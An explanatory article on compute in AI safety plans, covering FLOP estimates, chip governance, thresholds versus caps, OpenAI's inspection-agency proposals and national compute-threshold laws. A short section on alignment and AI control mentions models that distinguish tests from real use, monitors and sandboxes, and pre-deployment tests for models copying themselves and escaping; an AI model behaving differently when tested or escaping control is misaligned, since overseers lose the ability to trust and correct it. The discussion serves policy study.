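# Compute as a secondary element in AI developers' and alignment-first safety plans

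## What compute is and the parts it can play in a safety plan

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. Since about 2010, the most capable models have generally been the ones that took the most compute to build, so people who want to make advanced AI safe have often focused on regulating compute. Some of their plans rely on it entirely. One draft treaty, for example, would cap the amount that anyone may use. Most plans from AI developers, and those of many technical safety researchers, rely mainly on other things for safety, though they often mention compute. Examples range from OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspection agency to developers' calls in November 2026 for a slower pace. The role compute can play in such a plan depends on how developers make models.

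### Training, chips and FLOP

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of fragments, the result is a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

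This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts wrote and published in February 2026. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, and usually needs less compute. Running the finished model for users is called inference. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but there are so many answers that inference uses most AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

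The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. A data centre houses and cools thousands of them and links them with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Their power demand is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, large by the standards of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication or an addition. The total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training is the model's training compute, and researchers usually estimate it with a short formula:

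C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the 6. Each parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much, so 4 more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

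C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta has trained a model very close to the invented example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would finish the invented example in 100 hours at full speed, but real clusters don't sustain full speed. A run of this size is no longer large. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, repeats the estimate that the largest runs probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

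The formula counts arithmetic operations, which do not exactly track a model's size or ability. A small model can require a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some large models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, use only part of their weights for any given token, so N counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, an eighth of the total in the worked example.

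The bigger gap is that training compute does not measure how long a model thinks at inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Bookkeeping is also a problem, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, because companies do not always disclose or even track exactly what a training run used, and a developer could claim to have spread the compute over several models.

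### Why chips look governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute works as a policy tool because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute for frontier training is detectable because the data centres that house it are so large. One can cover several football fields and needs a power supply to match, and most are visible in satellite images. Most also do ordinary computing, so an inspector who has found one would still need the owner to monitor and report the workloads to know what it is running.

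Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. An official can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. Hardware is easier to quantify than a particular training run, for which Sastry and colleagues concede that measurement methods are not fully standardised.

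The supply chain is the most striking of the four because so few companies control it. At the time of the survey, NVIDIA had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. A government that can influence any of these companies can therefore influence everyone who wants to train a large model.

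The survey rates compute high on all four properties and rates no other input (data, algorithms, talent) high on any of them. A finished model scores low on detectability because one copy may run on a few dozen chips. Controls on compute can therefore catch a developer during training, but they do little once somebody has stolen or published the weights.

None of this is permanent. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also criticizes the policies themselves for tending to assume that hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

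### Five jobs for compute

Compute's lightest role is to trigger inspections. An agency uses chip counts, power use or declared training runs to decide where to send its inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one way to do this without reading anyone's data. Auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that fails to reply in time may be running an undeclared job. Any safety benefit comes from what the inspectors find and what anyone does about it.

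A legal threshold instead puts the duty on the developer, who must notify the government, test the model or share the results if training compute exceeds a given amount. Laws in several jurisdictions have used such thresholds.

A country can also deny compute to its rivals. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment do this without limiting what the exporting country's own companies may train. Belfield would use export controls differently and sell advanced chips only to states that accept inspection.

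Compute can also serve as a budget for safety research. Safety researchers need chips for their experiments, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes capability research, safety research and paying customers as competing for a developer's stock. Reserving a share for safety research therefore takes compute from one of the other two uses without limiting the developer's total compute. A promise to do so is also hard to police, because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and honest safety work can make models more capable.

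Finally, limits on compute can slow all AI developers. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to do this without endorsing them. Governments could set a yearly quota on chip production. They could also buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them at a chosen rate, perhaps filling half of all orders and reviewing the decision every six months. Or manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody can assemble a very large cluster. The survey lists drawbacks including higher prices, idle chips that lose value, and a sweeping power over an entire field that societies rarely give to officials.

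A brake also requires much more from inspectors than a trigger does. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for something else. A trigger for inspection can miss some chips and still be useful. Only a brake protects by keeping compute scarce, whereas a safety budget is supposed to provide more safety as compute increases.

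### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold determines which models a duty applies to, while a compute cap prohibits anything above it. Much confusion about these plans comes from treating every FLOP figure in a policy as a cap.

Suppose a government sets a rule for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26. Under a threshold, the developer may train the model but must notify the regulator and do the required tests, whereas a cap would forbid the run however well the model might do on those tests. The 400-billion-parameter model from the worked example takes less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so neither rule would apply to it.

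Either way the number is a stand-in. Regulators would rather sort models by what they can do, but, as Belfield explains, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when somebody may already have stolen it. Training compute is knowable in advance. As a stand-in it will sometimes be wrong, and the price of being wrong differs a lot. A threshold that catches a harmless model costs its developer some testing and paperwork, which is little beside the cost of the run. A cap that catches a harmless model costs the world that model. So a rough proxy may be good enough for a threshold and still be a poor basis for a cap. (Both miss the small specialised model with one dangerous skill.)

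Thresholds and caps also need to change differently over time. Belfield's threshold would rise so that it keeps applying to a handful of frontier systems. A cap that rose with the frontier would restrain nobody, and a cap meant to hold capabilities constant would have to fall as algorithms improved.

Licensing is an intermediate case. Belfield expects that duties above a compute threshold could grow into a requirement for a regulator's approval before training, which the regulator would refuse unless the risks were low enough. The regulator could therefore stop a run, but would base that decision on a risk assessment. The number of FLOP would only determine who has to apply, so it would still work as a threshold.

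### Alignment and AI control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Training does not guarantee this, because it shifts the weights toward whatever scores well, and a model might have taken on a different aim that scores as well in training as the intended one. The standard methods reward outputs that people prefer and then test for bad behaviour. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include behaviour, goals and values in their definition of alignment and note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. That emphasis is a concern because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

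AI control uses monitoring and restrictions meant to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. (Casper and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any monitoring of a finished system and intervention in it.) A developer might confine a model to a sealed-off computer environment, withhold passwords from it, read its written reasoning, have a second AI system review its actions, and shut it down when something looks wrong. A bank similarly protects itself without first proving that each cashier is honest. Control depends on the monitors understanding what they see, which probably gets harder as models become more capable than their monitors. Developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which leaves people with the problem of checking the overseers.

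Both kinds of work use compute, but neither requires anyone to limit it. An alignment-first plan is one that relies mainly on this work and treats limits on compute as optional or secondary.

### When compute counts as secondary

Compute is secondary in a plan if removing the compute element would leave the plan's main route to safety intact, however many pages the plan spends on compute. Removing the element means deleting the rule or promise about compute, not the hardware, since nobody can train a model without chips. This test shows what a plan depends on, but not whether the plan would work.

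An imaginary developer, Larkspur, promises to align each model, have outsiders test it before release, monitor it in use and hold it back if the tests go badly. It also supports a law requiring developers to report any run above 10^26 FLOP, sets aside 15 percent of its chips for safety research, and favours export controls. If all three compute elements were removed, test results could trigger the reporting duty instead. Safety research would probably slow down, and foreign rivals might catch up sooner, leaving Larkspur less time. The plan would be worse, perhaps much worse, but compute is secondary in it because Larkspur would still pursue safety by aligning, testing, monitoring and holding back its models.

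Six governments might agree to forbid any training run above 10^25 FLOP, register all advanced chips, send inspectors to data centres, and fund a very large programme of alignment research, intending to lift the cap when the research succeeds. Without the cap, the inspectors would have nothing to enforce, and developers would be free to build the systems the agreement was meant to postpone while the researchers were still working. Compute is primary in this plan, even if most of the money goes to alignment, because the plan relies on the cap to delay those systems until the research succeeds.

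Real proposals can be harder to classify. Belfield's scheme relies on evaluations and risk assessments to make models safe, and it sets no fixed cap on compute. Yet access to advanced chips is a key incentive for joining each of its institutions, and Belfield grants that the design would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on large concentrations of compute. Without that incentive, the scheme would still call for evaluations, but a reluctant government would have far less reason to submit to them. On balance, this makes compute a primary element of the scheme.

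## Compute as the trigger for international inspection

In May 2023, OpenAI proposed an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects. The proposal appeared in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans. They suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

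### What the 2023 proposal used compute for

The agency would have authority over any effort above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether models meet safety standards, restrict how widely they are deployed, and set security levels. OpenAI imagined that companies would voluntarily adopt parts of this first and that individual countries would follow. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

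OpenAI's plan uses compute in two ways. In the threshold, compute stands in for capability and determines which projects the agency covers. It also makes the scheme more practicable, because tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". An agency cannot test a model it does not know about, and a large data centre is easier to find than an algorithm. Compute has no other role in the plan. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure and no maximum, so a developer could train ever larger models as long as each one passed. Compute is therefore secondary, since the agency could still inspect, audit and restrict projects without it. But the agency would then depend on developers reporting themselves, and would lose its best means of finding a secret project.

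OpenAI's post does propose a way to limit the pace of development, but the limit applies to capability rather than compute. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the new agency backing the agreement. OpenAI did not say how to measure that growth, or what would happen to a company whose model exceeded the limit. Because capabilities often show only after training, such a company would already have built the model that the agreement was meant to delay.

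Below a "significant capability threshold", companies and open-source projects could build models without licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of the models available in 2023 to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have inspected any of them, even GPT-4, OpenAI's best. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small developers, but someone has to detect when a project crosses it.

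OpenAI also listed how to make a superintelligence safe as an open research question, so inspectors would be testing against standards nobody yet knew how to write. It ruled out stopping development because the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and the number of builders grows. It argued that a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Falling costs would also weaken a compute threshold, because if a given capability needs fewer chips every year, tracking chips will find fewer of the projects that matter. A few missed projects would do less damage to an inspection regime than to a global halt, so the problem is smaller for OpenAI's plan, but the post does not address it.

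### From a limit on compute to a licence for capabilities

Three months earlier, OpenAI had been willing to go further on compute. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, said it might at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. OpenAI also wanted independent audits before release, possibly independent review before training, public standards for when to stop a training run, and government insight into runs above a certain scale.

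A limit on the growth of compute is a cap that rises every year. It is much easier to measure than a limit on capability, but it misses better algorithms. Suppose developers agree that training compute may only double each year, while better algorithms make each FLOP three times as useful (both numbers are invented). Progress then continues as if compute had grown by

2 × 3 = 6

times a year. To hold the total to a doubling, the agreement would have to multiply compute by 2/3 each year, a cut of a third. A limit on capability growth would cover both sources of progress, if anyone could agree on a unit. That may be why OpenAI changed the wording by May, but it gave no reason, and the difference between two blog posts could also be loose drafting.

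Critics noticed that the February commitments were set far in the future. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that carries on as usual while planning to behave very well at some indefinite later date. The phrase "at some point" in the commitments invites this reading, but Altman was asking Congress for binding rules before the end of that spring.

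Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the exchanges. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time.

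Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the systems it covers. Altman said the easiest way would be to set a compute threshold, which would have to go up or down as people discover more efficient algorithms. He would prefer capability thresholds, which he called harder to do but more accurate. His examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" and suggested that policymakers examine intergovernmental oversight. He did not mention a compute threshold there.

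Chips mattered more in Altman's answer to Senator Dick Durbin, who asked how a US agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent and admitted that the idea sounds naive, but he thought it could work because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive GPUs, and US power over the companies involved. In this argument, compute gives the US leverage to make other countries join. OpenAI's post, published six days later, retains compute tracking but doesn't mention this leverage.

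Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more worried about staffing. He said Congress could create ten agencies, but companies would outmaneuver them if they lacked money and scientific expertise, and he counted the IAEA among regulators with past failures. Altman also warned that rules might slow American industry and let China get ahead. Two years later this had become his main theme. Fortune (2025) contrasts his call for a licensing agency with his Senate testimony of May 2025, in which he asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down".

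### How the IAEA works

The IAEA dates from 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states other than the five recognised nuclear powers (the US, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the agency check. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

The checks begin with a declaration. A state lists its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and each site keeps accounts. Over any period they should balance:

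MUF = (B + R) − (S + E)

MUF is "material unaccounted for", B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the site received or produced, S is what it shipped out or used up, and E is the measured stock at the end. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and finishes with 529 kg has an MUF of 1 kg. That is probably a measurement error. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 0.1 percent measurement error could hide the loss of that much, so besides checking the accounts, inspectors visit, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.

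If a state breaks the rules, the inspectors' findings go to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose binding sanctions. Enforcement can fail even when detection succeeds, as it did with North Korea. In 1992, samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and the board referred the case the following year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites, and the world learned the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

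The IAEA does not generally limit how much civilian nuclear material a country may have. Such limits come from separate deals, like the 2015 agreement that capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg. OpenAI's analogy therefore suits a plan that sets a compute threshold for inspection but does not cap compute. However, OpenAI's agency would have more authority over safety than the IAEA does. The IAEA's reactor safety standards are mostly advisory, and national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. OpenAI's agency would carry out inspections and also test models for safety and restrict their deployment itself.

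### Chips in place of plutonium

The first steps of the process carry over well to chips. Advanced chips, like plutonium, are hard to make and come from a small number of plants. A government could require owners to declare them. Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium, because chips can carry serial numbers and an inspector can count them exactly. But the owner would usually be a company, and inspectors could enter its buildings only if its government agreed. OpenAI's post places "any effort" under the agency but doesn't explain how governments would come to accept this.

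The trouble begins once the inspector has counted. Plutonium missing from a store is evidence of diversion. A chip can sit in its declared rack, with its seal intact, and train a forbidden model. An NVIDIA H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would then need

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

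or about 145 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP. A company with 400,000 chips could do this with 5 percent of its stock, and a perfect count would find nothing missing. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) makes the same contrast between enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine, and data centres, where outsiders see little of the training. The random cryptographic challenges that Belfield describes are one attempt at a solution. The technology still needs work, and IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and industry lead a consortium to prototype and deploy verification tools.

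The threshold is also less stable than in the nuclear case. Physics sets the amount of plutonium in a bomb, so 8 kg can stay a useful figure for decades. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year (again an invented rate), a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. The same 145 days of training would then need 2,500 H100s instead of 20,000, and about 3 megawatts instead of 25. An agency that left its threshold at 10^26 would miss the project. Altman is right that the number would have to change, but lowering it would give the agency many more ordinary data centres to inspect, just as the projects became easier to hide.

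The analogy is weakest once a model exists. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them freely and run them on too few chips for the agency to notice. After training, safety therefore depends on how well the developer guards the weights and on whether the model itself is safe. OpenAI's proposed agency would set security levels, which suggests that OpenAI saw part of this problem.

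The final step, referral to the Security Council, depends more on politics than on technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the same five have vetoes in the Security Council. They had good reason to support inspections that mostly applied to other countries. An AI agency would have to inspect the US and China above all, and either could veto action against itself. In practice, a referral would work against smaller countries, where the leading developers are not based.

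An inspection agency that knew of every large cluster and could test the models trained there would still catch many honest mistakes and make cheating slower and more expensive. It would be less effective against a determined government with efficient algorithms.

### The oversight bodies proposed in 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea in spring 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company supported a US-led governance body with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. Including China at least addresses the problem that either of the two main AI powers would have little reason to slow down if the regime didn't cover the other.

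OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) is a blueprint for federal law in the US alone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but would not "approve or block deployments". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint does include compute, but in a strategy for national resilience alongside biodefence and cybersecurity.

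Six days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and enable the world to slow frontier development when safety work and society need time to catch up. This repeats the 2023 post's proposal for slowing development, but drops the annual rate. In the same essay, they say OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, and they think AI systems working with OpenAI's own researchers may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The organisation they propose would therefore have to be able to slow the research they are trying to automate.

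Altman filled in some details in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, after a G7 summit in France. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and guard against commercial pressure to race. According to *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026), an Arabic translation of the article, states would become members by following the forum's rules, and their companies would submit to regular audits and certification. In return, both would get reliable access to advanced AI systems. He suggests starting with the G7 countries and again cites the IAEA, along with aviation safety and international finance. He warns that without global standards, strict and perhaps unilateral restrictions may be the only option left.

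Altman follows the IAEA model most closely in its reward, offering AI systems where the IAEA offers civilian nuclear technology. Belfield's scheme would offer chips instead. Altman's reward should attract countries that cannot build frontier models, but it gives much less reason to join to China, which builds its own and is not in the G7. The forum would also depend on the companies it audits to deliver or withhold the reward.

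Two weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different model. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the industry would pay for the body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that supervises American brokers and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. Without a similar law, an AI version could only ask its members to obey. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for something closer to the Federal Aviation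 Administration, a government agency that can refuse to certify an aircraft. SiliconANGLE describes this approach as more prescriptive than Altman's forum.

By September, OpenAI was asking for binding rules again. In *The AI policy window is open* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation of the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI was also working with Anthropic and Google on a voluntary body similar to FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

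| Proposal | Part played by compute | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Possible threshold; tracked to find projects | An international authority; no sanction specified |
| US-led body with China, May 2026 | None in The Express Tribune's account | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | Part of national resilience | CAISI evaluates but cannot block |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | None | Nobody named |
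| Altman's forum, July 2026 | None | Auditors certify companies; access depends on following the rules |
| Hassabis's body, July 2026 | Press accounts describe review before release, not a compute threshold | An industry-funded body under US oversight |
| Amodei's aviation model | None in SiliconANGLE's account | A government regulator, if it follows the aviation model |
| Lehane, September 2026 | None; duties follow capabilities | The US government at home; nobody named abroad |

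Compute has almost disappeared as a trigger. This may not matter much for a domestic regulator, because the few American companies at the frontier are well known and a law can cover them based on what their models do. But an international body needs to find unannounced projects, and the compute trigger in the 2023 post was a partial way to do that. The later proposals put more emphasis on slowing down but give less detail on how outsiders could check whether anyone had.

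SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. The US government has shown little interest in an enforceable agreement. On 23 September, Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also spoke in favour of global cooperation at the UN, and that President Trump said the US "rejects" global governance. The US might still lead a coalition on technical standards, as OpenAI had asked two days earlier, but an agency with authority over American companies would require much more from it.

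In October, Altman described three possible endgames to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, gives the details. The leading laboratories could merge, which Altman called the "Demis" plan. One company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others, a plan he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligence. Or the world could create an agency like the IAEA, with checks on developers whose models reach a certain level of capability. Altman preferred the agency and opposed the single winner. Only the single-winner plan uses compute to stop other developers, since the leading firm "melts everyone else's GPUs".

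He also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to agree. That position is understandable for one company, but if every company takes it, none will slow down until an agency exists that can make them all do so. OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, and Amodei's essays on pacing look for ways to slow down sooner. The voluntary standards body is closer to existing than such an agency. Huxiu reports that it is expected to launch in late 2026 or early 2027, and in October the companies were still arguing about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

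## Compute thresholds in national and regional AI law

Nobody has set up the international agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023, but several governments have written compute thresholds into their own laws. The thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and none of them caps the compute a developer may use. The last column of the table applies each law to the model from the opening section, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

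| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status | The 3.6 × 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government; share test results | Revoked January 2025 | Below the line |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce risks; report incidents | In force | Above the line |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million of compute | Safety plan; ability to shut the model down; audits | Vetoed September 2024 | Below the line |
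| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 | Below, unless later training adds enough |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As in SB 53, after amendment | Publish safety protocols; report incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As under SB 53 |

### What the laws require

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a company training a larger model had to tell the government, report how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. No model on the market had exceeded the threshold yet. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should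 Too*. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but most state bills still use the figure as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show that its capabilities fall short of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who ignore their duties. The lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true counts are probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. Meta's largest Llama 3 model,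 at 3.8 × 10^25, falls on the same side of every threshold as the invented model.

SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest duties of the five. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because of its threshold. He wrote that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

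A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides developers into two groups. Anyone who trains a model above the line, or starts a run intended to cross it, is a "frontier developer". That company must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The invented model would therefore come under the law if its developer spent more than

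10^26 − 3.6 × 10^25 = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

on improving it.

New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The bill the legislature first passed had a $100 million cost floor and a separate test for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes these changes. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which uses the same threshold and also requires outside evaluation. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), but the three states will accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards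 for some of the duties they impose.

### What the developers objected to

Large developers strongly opposed some of these laws, mostly because of the duties they imposed. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, that the federal government, not states, should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development, and Google also sent him its concerns. Anthropic asked for amendments, mainly to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted some of them, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These arguments concerned who should regulate and what developers should have to do, so they would apply at almost any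 threshold.

In its letter about SB 53 a year later, OpenAI asked California to avoid duplication by treating a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The code is voluntary and explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. Meta refused to sign it, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google also signed, but complained about copyright rules, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

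Objections to the number itself have been milder. In its May 2023 blueprint for governing AI, Microsoft favoured licences for highly capable models and called training compute a workable but imperfect proxy for capability that better algorithms would probably make obsolete. Altman told the Senate much the same that month. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", warned that some powerful models might not be covered, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

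According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 by removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and taking away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also excluded every model below the compute threshold, which made that threshold more important. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. CSIS reports that mandatory outside evaluation was removed from New York's bill after fierce opposition.

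None of this shows that the companies think 10^26 is the right number. A frontier developer would exceed almost any threshold a legislator would set, so it has more to gain from lighter duties than from a higher threshold.

### The technical case against a fixed threshold

A fixed FLOP threshold rests on four assumptions, all of which critics have challenged. The first is that more training compute means more capability and more risk. The others are that a given amount of compute will keep producing roughly the same capability, that most of a model's capability comes from the compute used to train it, and that nobody can reuse the results of someone else's training.

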